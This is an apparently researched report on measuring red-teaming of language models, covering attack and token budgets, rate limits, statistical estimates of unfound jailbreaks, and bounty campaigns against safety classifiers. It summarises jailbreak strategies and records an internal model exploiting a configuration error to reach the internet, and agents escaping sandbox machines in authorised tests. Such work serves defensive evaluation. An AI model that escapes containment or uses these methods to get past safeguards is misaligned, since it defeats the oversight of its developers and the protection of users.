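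Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that attempts beyond the fiftieth add little. That is true of every model except gpt-oss-120B if a score of 4 counts as success. Under the strict standard, however, the success rate rose between 50 and 100 attempts by 22 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 26 for gpt-oss-120B. A tester who stopped at 50 attempts on gpt-oss-120B would have missed more than a third of the behaviours that the attacker eventually elicited in full.

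The order in which testers try attacks can matter as much as how many they try. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) takes 30 known attacks and allows only five attempts per harmful request. The researchers compared several ways of choosing which attacks to try first against OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Order of attacks | Success on first attempt | Within 3 | Within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
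| Random | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| Ranked by past success | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Ranked by past success, updated with each result | 43.2% | 69.2% | 77.6% |
| Ranked by a language model, updated with each result | 44% | 73.8% | 79.8% |

Knowing which attacks had worked before raised the success rate within five attempts from 19% to 77%. This supports OpenAI's argument that returning testers get more done in a short window. But the knowledge goes out of date when the defences change. When the researchers added a filter for harmful content, the success rate within five attempts fell from 77% to 19% for a fixed ranking of attacks, and the attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten. Updating the ranking after each result, with a language model's help, raised the rate to 34.6%.

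The language model's advice reduced the tokens used for attacks from about 3,500 to 2,400 per request, but choosing the order took nearly 11,900 more. Most of those came from a cache, which providers usually bill at a discount. A simple statistical rule that updated the ranking used about as few attack tokens, needed no extra model and did almost as well against the unfiltered GPT-5.2. A tester short of money would probably choose the rule, though the advice might be worth paying for when attempts on the target are limited.

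### Charging attackers for each attempt

An ordinary success rate gives the same credit to an attack that works at once as to one that needs hundreds of calls. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that the second deserves less, because every extra call gives the provider's monitoring another chance to notice. They give each successful attack a score of:

1 − *c* × (*K*/*N*)²

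Here *K* is the number of calls after the first, *N* is the largest number allowed, and *c* sets the size of the penalty. Menon and Cheng chose 0.2 for *c*. A success halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. Failures score zero.

The measure was tested on three small open models. On the Zephyr model, an attack called PAIR, which rewrites its prompt up to 20 times, succeeded on 60% of requests, but the penalty lowered its score to 48%. PAP, which rewrites the request once, succeeded on about 61% and received no penalty, so its score did not change.

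The method also has a weakness, because its formula divides each attack's calls by that attack's own limit. PAIR used all 20 of its steps every time, so it lost exactly a fifth of its success rate on all three models, the maximum penalty. GCG, which could take up to 250 steps, lost only about 15%, even though a provider would have had far more chances to notice 250 calls than 20. GCG also needs access to a model's internal calculations, so an attacker would normally run it on a private copy, where no provider is watching.

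Publishing the number of calls each successful attack took would be more useful than publishing a single discounted score, because readers could then apply their own estimate of how quickly a provider would ban the attacker.

### Tokens as the budget for agents

Counting attempts works poorly for an agent that may spend hours on one task, so testers usually limit the tokens it can use instead. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a model for cybersecurity work, argues that a score on the hacking benchmark Cybench, reported without the budget, reflects the budget as much as the model. Developers often publish the best result from several long attempts. *CT0* accepts such results as upper limits for judging risk, but they don't belong on the same chart as results from a single attempt with a fixed budget.

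AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. AISI found that success on its short hacking tasks rose steadily with the budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed 50 million. The latest models kept improving beyond 100 million. On public software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

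AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks how their hacking skills change over time. The cap keeps results comparable between models, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without it, AISI said, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on almost all of AISI's longest tasks. The trend probably understates what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

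Larger budgets don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger budget. On tasks the models could solve, nearly all successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and progress slowed sharply after 150,000. METR likewise saw little gain beyond 5 million tokens with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

These findings are compatible if extra tokens help only a model that can keep making progress. An agent that has misunderstood a task may repeat itself until the budget runs out, while a stronger one uses the remaining tokens to try another approach. In that case, a cap that was high enough for one generation of models could be too low to show much of what the next can do, and testers would need to recheck it with each release.

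The effect of spending also depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents' scores on Cybench rose with spending, but on a benchmark of defensive security work the highest-spending runs weren't necessarily the best. The researchers ran each task once with a high limit, then worked out which successes would have come in time under a lower one. Testers with only a few days could do the same to get results for many budgets from one set of long runs. But an agent that knows its budget is small might work differently, so the estimates for low budgets may be somewhat too pessimistic.

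OpenAI's attacks on its own containment system show how much compute a developer can use when nobody caps the search. On 20 September 2026, one of its internal research models exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited internet access. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but the training run continued until about two and a half hours after the first connection. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, then had teams of its strongest agents attack the system. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens.

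The agents broke out of several of the virtual machines meant to isolate them. They also found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that offered a limited connection to the internet, and ways to pass information between separate machines, though most of these were slow. OpenAI had told them to look for such flaws and gave some of them source code, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted. OpenAI described the work in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, 33 days after the September incident.

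At AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, 100 billion tokens would allow 40,000 attempts. Using them all within a week would require about 10 million tokens a minute, day and night. An outside tester with a week's access would need the developer's permission to work at close to that rate, and someone to pay for it.

### Should testers face the same limits as attackers?

One argument for keeping testers under ordinary limits is that attackers on a public product face rate limits, monitoring and bans as well as the model's refusals. If a jailbreak takes 50,000 attempts to find and the provider usually bans an account within 100 attempts, a test without those limits exaggerates the danger. Menon and Cheng's case for counting calls is based on the same idea. Limits also protect a developer's computing capacity, which it may need for other work just before a launch.

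Under the same rate limit, a tester can send far fewer requests than an attacker who has more time and more accounts. At 60 requests a minute, a tester with one account and three days can send about 259,000 requests. An attacker with ten accounts and 90 days can send about 78 million, or 300 times as many, without exceeding the limit on any account. To match that total in three days, the tester would need a limit of 18,000 requests a minute.

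Attackers can also do most of their searching where no limit applies, then send the target model too few requests for a rate limit to stop them. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed attacks on the open model gpt-oss-120B, then sent the 40 strongest to commercial models without changing them. The attacks worked 70% of the time on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% of the time (seven of 40) on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

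GPT-Red used a similar method against an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then attacked the real system and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Counting only the queries to the real system would have missed most of the work.

A universal jailbreak strengthens the case for lifting limits. Only one attacker has to find it, and anyone can use it once someone publishes it, so the effort of finding it protects other users only until then.

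Developers can measure both how well a model resists attacks and how well monitoring catches them if they test the two separately. Testers need high limits and no bans while they search for weaknesses. They can then replay the attacks that worked through ordinary accounts to see whether monitoring would have caught them, and how soon. If customer limits apply throughout a test, developers can't tell whether the model resisted the attacks or the tester ran out of attempts.

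OpenAI has adjusted access for at least one tester, UK AISI, by creating custom configurations based on the institute's early results to make its testing more effective. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Using manual and automated attacks, it found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, which OpenAI used to measure and strengthen those systems. The interface that OpenAI gave the firms attacking GPT-6 Astra improved their feedback but did not necessarily allow them more attempts.

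Outside testers have publicly described mostly limits on time, as with Astra, and missing features, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Limits on requests per minute are much less prominent, so it is hard to tell whether developers routinely raise them for testers or testers rarely reach them. These are among the easiest limits to remove, since raising a cap takes far less time than delaying a release.

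## Estimating what testers have not yet found

When testing ends, the developer has to judge how much the testers missed. Software engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They plot the number of distinct defects found against the effort spent looking, which gives a discovery curve. When further testing of the same kind finds almost nothing new, the testing has reached saturation.

A reliability growth model is a formula that engineers fit to a discovery curve to estimate how many defects remain. Two such models can fit the same findings equally well and still give very different estimates of how many remain.

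### Two curves through the same findings

Goel and Okumoto published one of the best-known models in 1979. It predicts the number of defects found by time *t*:

m(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

Here *a* is the total number of defects and *b* is the rate at which testers find each one. In this model, every remaining defect is equally easy to find, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the number left, and the curve levels off at *a*.

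Musa and Okumoto proposed a different formula in 1984:

m(*t*) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λθ*t*)

In this model, λ is the initial rate of discovery, and each finding lowers the rate by a fraction of about θ. The model suits a product with a few obvious defects and many obscure ones. The total number of findings grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

Suppose a red team finds 30 weaknesses in its first week and 15 more in its second. Under Goel–Okumoto, the pace halves every week, so *a* is 60 and *b* is about 0.69. Musa–Okumoto fits the same counts exactly, with λ at about 50 findings a week and θ at about 0.032.

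| End of week | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 55 |
| 4 | 56 | 63 |
| 10 | 60 | 89 |
| 52 | 60 | 139 |

After two weeks, the team has found three-quarters of the weaknesses if one curve is right, but has no total to compare with if the other is. A third week of testing would hardly help to tell which is right, because the two predictions for that week differ by fewer than three findings. Discovery depends partly on luck, and a week with 7.5 expected findings will often produce anything from five to ten. If the team found nine, either curve could be right.

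The estimate would be rough even if the team knew that Goel–Okumoto was the right model. If the team had by chance made 11 findings in the second week instead of 15, the formula would predict a total of 47, and with 19 findings it would predict 82. Since o1, most outside organisations' testing windows have lasted two weeks or less, which is too short for weekly totals to give a precise estimate.

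### Counting types of attack as ecologists count species

Weekly totals don't show how often testers ran into each weakness. Ecologists use this kind of information to estimate how many species live in a forest when they have caught only some of the animals. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which a program sends huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to software and checks for crashes. The paper treats each input as a captured animal and the input's path through the code as its species.

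Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already found provide almost all the available information about those still missing. If surveyors keep catching species they have seen many times, they have probably found most of the species present. If many species have turned up only once, surveyors have probably missed others.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the sample size. Suppose a red team has made 400 successful attacks of 60 types, 24 of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack is of a new type is 24/400, or 6%, so the team should expect a new type after about 17 more successes.

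That figure applies only to successful attempts, and most attempts fail. If 1% of attempts succeed, about one attempt in 1,700 will produce a new type. At 60 requests a minute, a script would make that many in about 28 minutes.

A formula known as Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of types, including those nobody has seen:

*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

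*S* is the number of types found, *n* is the number of observations, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of types seen once and twice. For the red team this gives 60 + (399/400) × 576/24, or about 84, so at least 24 types remain to be found. The estimate is a lower bound because testers can't tell from a sample of 400 how many types are so rare that they would take thousands of successes to appear.

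Böhme also gives a formula for how many types further testing should find. Another 400 successful attacks would reveal about 15 of the 24 missing types. Ecologists generally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample size, so a team with a week's data could forecast a second week but shouldn't forecast a year.

To see how well such estimates work, Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. One of them was an image-processing library, libjpeg-turbo:

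| Time | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Estimated share of paths found | Expected wait for a new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 447 | 70 | 77.6% | About 1.5 minutes |
| 24 hours | 95 | 42 | 97.9% | About 15 minutes |

AFL ran for six more days but found no crash, and the estimated share rose to only 99.7%. Someone who stopped after one day would have missed very little.

But the estimate at 12 hours was too high, even though Chao1 is meant to give a lower bound. It implied about 6,370 paths in total, but AFL had found only 5,392 after a week, and by then the estimate had fallen to 5,408. This is probably because AFL doesn't sample at random. It builds new inputs from those that reached new paths, so at any moment it may have just entered an area where it has reached each path only once, which raises the estimate.

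Adaptive searching can also make the formula's prediction too low. Ten minutes into a run on the same library, AFL had covered 70.5% of the code's statements, and the formula predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after five more minutes. It reached 83.3%. Böhme calls an apparent plateau like this a false asymptote. One cause is a file format that begins with a fixed code, because a fuzzer reaches almost none of the program until it happens to produce that code. The bibliography of *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) lists later papers on estimating saturation (2023) and extrapolating coverage (2024).

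Red teams also work with small samples. In one survey that Böhme describes, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from less than half a hectare of forest. A fuzzer can collect a million inputs in a few minutes. Human red-teamers collect at a pace closer to the ecologists', and a campaign with only a few hundred successes gives a much less certain estimate of what remains unfound than the tens of millions of inputs from the fuzzer AFL.

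### The rising cost of new findings

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how bug discovery grows with computing power, using two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, they could find the same bugs in half the time. To keep finding more bugs in the same time, they had to keep multiplying the number of machines, and each multiplication added about the same number of bugs.

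Böhme and Falk illustrate this with a hypothetical case. Google's fuzzer has stopped finding new bugs when run on 25,000 machines, so Google runs it on 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would then find at most five more.

Each bug has its own chance of turning up on a single input. Extra inputs mainly find bugs of intermediate rarity, because the fuzzer has already found the common ones and the very rare ones need still more inputs. If bugs are spread evenly across the scale of difficulty, each doubling of effort finds about the same number of new ones, as in the Musa–Okumoto curve. In the example above, each doubling of a long campaign adds about 22 findings.

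Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by recording ordinary campaigns and dividing the times by the number of machines, assuming that none would lose time coordinating. Their result about finding the same bugs faster therefore follows almost directly from their method, and finding new bugs would take more machines than their figures show. The pattern was also uneven. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the library libxml2, coverage rose unexpectedly after a slower period.

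The growing effort needed to find each new weakness doesn't always protect a model from a determined attacker. If an attacker could make 300 times as many attempts as the red team that found 45 weaknesses in two weeks, as in the rate-limit example, the attacker would find another 15 under Goel–Okumoto and about another 170 under Musa–Okumoto. Both figures assume that the developer fixed nothing and that the attacker used the red team's methods.

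### How the models did on web browsers

Software companies and researchers record security flaws for years after a product's release, so discovery models can be checked against what people later found. Nguyen and Massacci (2012), in *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, fitted six models to the flaws reported in 17 releases of Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer. They rejected a model for a release if the gap between its curve and the data was too large to be chance, called the fit good if the gap was very small, and called anything in between inconclusive.

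| Model | Shape of the curve | Releases where it survived, of 17 | Good fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhazmi–Malaiya | S-shaped, with a ceiling | 14 | 3 |
| Goel–Okumoto, adapted by Rescorla | Flattens to a ceiling | 9 | 4 |
| Musa–Okumoto | Flattens without a ceiling | 9 | 5 |
| Rescorla's quadratic | Bends according to a steadily changing pace | 8 | 2 |
| Straight line | Constant pace | 6 | 2 |
| Anderson | Logarithmic | 1 | 0 |

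Nguyen and Massacci rejected 55 of the 102 fits. The Alhazmi–Malaiya model survived most often, but 11 of its 14 results were inconclusive. In this model, discoveries start slowly while people learn the software, continue at a steady rate, and then decline as users and researchers move to newer products. Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto, which engineers designed for ordinary bugs, did worse. Nguyen and Massacci suggest that company testers stop once a product is reliable enough, while a community keeps looking for security flaws.

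No model fitted Firefox 1.0. People found flaws in it at a steady pace for about 20 months and then almost none for the next 20, so in the third year discovery appeared to have reached saturation. The count began to rise again long after Mozilla had stopped supporting the release, because newer versions of Firefox still contained much of its code and researchers kept finding flaws there. Nguyen and Massacci conclude that long-lived software can go through more than one period of saturation.

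The plateau probably also reflected how many people were looking for flaws. The browser data counted flaws by month since release, but not the hours researchers spent searching. A curve plotted by month can flatten because fewer flaws remain or because people have lost interest. Red teams can avoid part of this problem by plotting findings against person-hours or attempts.

A vulnerability discovery model may fit past data and still predict badly. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) therefore tested eight models on 30 releases of four browsers, fitting them to early months and checking their predictions against later ones. In a browser's first year, a straight line gave the best predictions for up to 12 months ahead. The Alhazmi–Malaiya curve did best in the second and third years. Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto were adequate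 only for three-month forecasts in the first year.

If a straight line predicts best, the data can't yet give a useful estimate of the total. The curve for browser flaws took more than a year to bend reliably. Red teams work far more intensively than the public, so their curves may bend sooner, but the browser results are a reason to distrust a total estimated from the first few points.

### Assumptions that language models break

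Every estimate above depends on counting distinct weaknesses, which was already hard for browsers. Nguyen and Massacci found one memory flaw in Firefox 13 that Mozilla's security advisories listed once, while its bug tracker and the US national vulnerability database each listed it three times. But a software bug sits in particular lines of code, so an engineer can check whether one correction stops two crashes. Red teams have no agreed test of whether two jailbreaks are the same, so an attack that combines role-play with misspelling might count as one type or two.

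The choice can change an estimate enormously. A team could sort the same 400 successful attacks in at least three ways:

| Sorting rule | Types found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Estimated total, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1% | 32 |
| Medium | 60 | 24 | 12 | 6% | 84 |
| Fine | 150 | 90 | 30 | 22.5% | 285 |

The team has found almost all the types under the coarse rule but barely half under the fine one. Both rules are reasonable, since a developer training a model against broad tactics might prefer coarse types, while one filtering out particular phrasings would need fine ones.

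Language models' answers are also partly random. An input that crashes a program will usually crash it again, but in the Best-of-N study, an altered request that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. Testers therefore have to decide how often an attack must succeed before it counts as a weakness. Lowering this threshold increases the number of weaknesses, so the fixed total in the Goel–Okumoto model depends on their choice.

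Randomness also makes judging errors more harmful. A false alarm usually looks unlike any other finding, so it tends to be recorded as a type seen once, the kind that most affects the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates. If ten of the 24 types seen once were mistakes by the judge, removing them would lower the estimated total from 84 to 58.

Fixes cause a different problem for each approach. Goel–Okumoto describes a process in which engineers remove defects as they find them and introduce no new ones. Species estimates work only if weaknesses stay in place, because they rely on seeing the same type again. If a developer fixed each of 60 weaknesses as soon as someone reported it, every type would appear exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding is new would be 100%.

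Fixing a language model may also mean training it further, which can change its answers to requests unrelated to the weakness. Some old findings then stop working and new ones become possible. Nguyen and Massacci counted each browser release separately because consecutive versions of Firefox could differ in 30% or more of their code. By the same reasoning, a red team should start a new count with every checkpoint. A single curve for GPT-4o's whole campaign would have mixed findings from several snapshots.

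Testers don't work independently either. They copy each other's tricks, which makes a search look more complete than it is. Suppose a team meeting covers 12 of the 24 types seen only once, and a colleague then successfully repeats each of the 12. The team now has 412 successes, with 12 types seen once and 24 seen twice. The chance that the next success is new falls from 6% to 3%, and the estimated total falls from 84 to 63, although the team has found no new types. Leaving deliberate repeats out of the count would solve this, but only if testers record where each idea came from.

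Learning has the opposite effect on the curve, because a tester who has worked out how a model reasons may find more flaws in the third week than in the first. In the Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto models, the rate of discovery can only fall, so neither can describe this. The S-shaped browser model can, but testers can't predict from the slow start how long the productive middle phase will last.

Red teams also move between subjects, and a total for the whole campaign hides the differences between them. The 6% chance of a new type could come from 300 successes on hacking, with three types seen only once, and 100 on biology, with 21 types seen only once. The chance would then be 1% for hacking and 21% for biology. A manager who saw only the overall figure might end the campaign when biology testing had hardly begun. Estimating the chance for each subject would prevent that, although each estimate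 would rest on a smaller sample.

### What researchers have tried on language models

The commonly used attack success rate doesn't measure how varied the attacks are. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) points out that an automated attacker may become very good at one successful attack and never find a second, so it introduced measures of how many unique successful attacks a method can find for each harmful request.

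*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of searching OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for six kinds of failure, such as leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming. It measured each method's discovery rate (distinct confirmed weaknesses per unit of time) and coverage (how many of the six categories had at least one weakness). With the same query budget, three human experts found 12 weaknesses, a set of known attack templates found 18, an existing automated attacker found 23 and the paper's own program found 47.

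When the researchers no longer required the program to spread its search across categories, it still found 44 weaknesses, almost the same number as with the requirement, but in only two of the six categories. A developer looking only at the total would have missed the narrower coverage.

The program found 47 weaknesses with a budget of 1,000 prompts, 49 with 2,000 and 52 with no limit. Its findings per prompt suggest that the unlimited run used roughly 4,700 prompts. These results allow a small test of the two reliability growth models. A Goel–Okumoto curve through the results at 1,000 and 2,000 prompts levels off at about 49, below the 52 found in the longest run. A Musa–Okumoto curve through the same two points predicts between 51 and 52 for that run.

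This is weak evidence for Musa–Okumoto, since a difference of three findings between separate runs could easily be chance. The fitted curve also implies an impossible pace of discovery at the start, so it can describe only the later part of the search. But the results fit Böhme and Falk's pattern, with two or three extra findings for each doubling of effort.

Over a 20-hour run, the simpler methods found weaknesses quickly and then stopped making progress, while Wei and colleagues' program kept finding more. Someone using only a simpler method would have seen discoveries level off even though the model still had many weaknesses. Wei and colleagues ran their main tests on one fairly small model and relied on experts to confirm what an automatic detector had flagged.

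*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from ecology to compare automated attackers on GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers labelled each successful attack using a list of 397 detailed strategies. They then shuffled the order of the successes 80 times and averaged the number of distinct strategies found after one success, two successes and so on. Ecologists call the result a rarefaction curve, and they compare surveys of different sizes by reading each curve at the same number of animals.

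For the same number of successes, the researchers' attacker used 1.6 to 2 times as many strategies as an earlier one, depending on the model. The ten most common strategies made up only about half of all uses, and the rest were spread across many less common ones. The strategies also differed between models. Fictional framing was the most common against GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions succeeded most often against the other two. A list of weaknesses found in one company's model is therefore a poor guide to the weaknesses of another's.

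Microsoft is a developer, so these curves are a rare published example from a developer's researchers. But they compare attack programs on other companies' models and don't track a campaign before a release. The fixed list also limits what the curves can show, because an attack unlike any of its 397 strategies has no label of its own. Counting the strategies that appeared once and those that appeared twice would allow a Chao1 estimate of how many others on the list might work, but not of how many strategies are missing from the list.

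How testers search limits what they can find, even when the attacks are otherwise similar. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared two versions of an automated search on four open models, with 120 runs on each. One used a judge's scores to decide which attacks to develop, and the other used a measure of how the target model was likely to continue its answer. The two versions succeeded at similar rates overall, but on every model each found some jailbreaks that the other missed.

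### Deciding when to stop

The time since the last discovery can be a poor guide to when to stop testing. In Böhme's run on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path after 12 hours, although the estimated wait was about 1.5 minutes. After 24 hours, it had found one only 31 seconds earlier, although the estimated wait had risen to 15 minutes. A tester relying on the time since the last discovery would have stopped at 12 hours with plenty left to find, and continued at 24 hours with little left. That measure could also change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

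Testers could instead stop when the Good–Turing estimate falls to a set limit. Böhme describes a client who wants the chance of finding a flaw on the next input to be below one in 100 million, and shows how to calculate the extra testing needed. A red team with 400 successful attacks might set its limit at 1%, which would allow no more than four types of attack seen only once. Choosing the limit and the rules for sorting attacks before testing begins would prevent a team under deadline pressure from merging types to meet the limit.

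Testers can also decide when to stop by comparing costs. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* weighs the cost of running more tests and handling the bugs they find against the expected cost of responding to flaws left in the product. Further testing is worthwhile as long as finding and handling the next flaw costs less than leaving it for someone else to discover.

Applying that rule requires a forecast, which depends on the choice of curve. Suppose the red team in the first example has worked for ten weeks and each week costs $100,000. Musa–Okumoto predicts 2.8 findings in week 11, at about $36,000 each, while Goel–Okumoto predicts 0.03, at about $3.4 million each. By then the team could tell which curve fits better by whether it had found closer to 60 weaknesses or 89, but a team that has to decide after two weeks could not.

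Automated searches can apply a simpler rule. Wei and colleagues designed their program to stop when it runs out of prompts or when further prompts add little coverage. This saves money, but it measures only whether that program can still find anything new. Testers can check a plateau by switching to a different method or to people with different training. For instance, OpenAI's search for new techniques against GPT-6 Astra found jailbreaks that variations on known attacks had missed.

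## What campaigns show about time spent and weaknesses found

Developers seldom publish both the effort behind a red-teaming campaign and what it found, though Anthropic, UK AISI and Gray Swan have done so several times since 2025. In the best-known earlier example, from 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic released 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers and found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. That study is now mainly of historical interest, because the attackers were mostly trying to get offensive or harmful replies from a chatbot, which is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

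### Anthropic's bounty and its public demonstration

Anthropic has published the most about time spent and weaknesses found, from its tests of Constitutional Classifiers. These are language models that read a user's messages and the main model's answers, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution.

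*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To earn the full $15,000, they had to find a single method that got the prototype to answer all ten, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

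About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. It counted 183 as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months, a figure the researchers derived from usage logs and calibrated with a survey of participants. The 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which is presumably why Anthropic gave the figure as "over 3,000" in its own summary.

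Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained a universal jailbreak. Nine reports answered more than six questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the researchers required the full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Many of the best results came from exploiting the grading, either by rewording a question until it sounded harmless or by producing answers that scored points because they were very long.

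The questions also differed in difficulty. Testers got an answer to the hardest one in only four reports, and to the easiest in more than 30. If Anthropic had chosen ten easier questions, the same people might have found a universal jailbreak in the same number of hours.

One report did seem to answer every question. The researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. They did not count it as a failure of the filter, though an attacker would get the answer either way.

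In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), later updated with the results, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Participants had to pass eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four people did so on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another had a nearly universal one, but had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question.

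The public demonstration took fewer hours than the bounty, so extra time can't explain why it succeeded. Several other things had changed:

- The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's own website, which made it safer but impractical. The public week probably used a later version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic found the two similarly robust in automated tests, but those tests used attacks that the company had generated itself.
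- Bounty participants could usually resubmit a report once, after learning which of their answers had passed. In the demonstration, an automatic grader told people whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find that out.
- The demonstration had eight questions on one subject, while the bounty had ten on four.
- Anyone could join the demonstration, while Anthropic had selected the bounty's participants.

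Chance may explain some of the difference. If the true rate in both campaigns was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 4,720-hour campaign would find none about 28% of the time. But four people passed every level of the demonstration, and nobody passed all ten questions in the bounty. At a rate of four per 3,700 hours, a 4,720-hour campaign would find none less than 1% of the time. At least one of the other changes almost certainly made the task easier.

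The timing of the successes is also hard to interpret, because prize money may have contributed as much as accumulated work to the late ones. If people spread their effort evenly over the week, they had worked about 2,600 hours before anyone passed all eight levels, which suggests that the last two days were more productive than the first five. But Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day.

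### Anthropic's later classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes bounty campaigns against four later filter designs. There, a jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Filter design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts per high-risk jailbreak | Hours the finders reported |
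|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 27 on average, for the four that answered all eight questions |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 100, for the one that answered all eight |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 33 on average |
| The final version, whose cheap filter reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 30 |

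The campaign against the final version took an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, which its finder reported developing in 30 hours. Either figure could be called the hours per serious finding, though the first is 58 times the second. A developer planning a campaign needs the larger figure because it can't know in advance which tester will succeed. The smaller figure is closer to the time a skilled person who happened to have the right idea would need to develop the attack.

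The final version has the lowest rate of findings, but the evidence that it is the strongest is weaker than it looks in the table. If it had been no better than the separate filters, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it had only matched the design that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter, they would have found one or none almost half the time. A campaign as large as the first, with 695,000 attempts, would have been a better test.

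Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of any design. With a single finding, the minimum is the time that finding took, while 13 findings give 13 chances for a quick discovery. They prefer the rate per thousand attempts for this reason.

The campaigns also became better at attracting serious attacks. Anthropic raised the top reward from $25,000 to as much as $35,000, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and paid more for methods that answered every question. These changes should make findings more likely, so a falling rate of findings is better evidence of progress than it would be under constant rules. However, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, and the new ones might have been harder.

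Participants in the bounty on the design that combines a low-compute filter with a stronger one found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's 569,000 attempts therefore showed what its participants could do, which was less than better-equipped attackers could.

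Jailbreaks also vary in how much they damage the model's answers. Anthropic tried two attacks that split up a request and disguised the reply, and measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. It fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A tester who stops at the first attack that works may miss a later one that leaves the model much more useful.

### How long experts need

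The UK's AI Security Institute measures effort by how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak that draws answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By December 2025, it had found such a jailbreak in every system it had tested.

The institute's 40-fold difference between two models comes from a test of requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the earlier model, but needed more than seven hours and had to use a new attack on one released six months later. The institute did not name either model, so readers can't tell how much of the difference came from six months of progress and how much from any differences between the companies.

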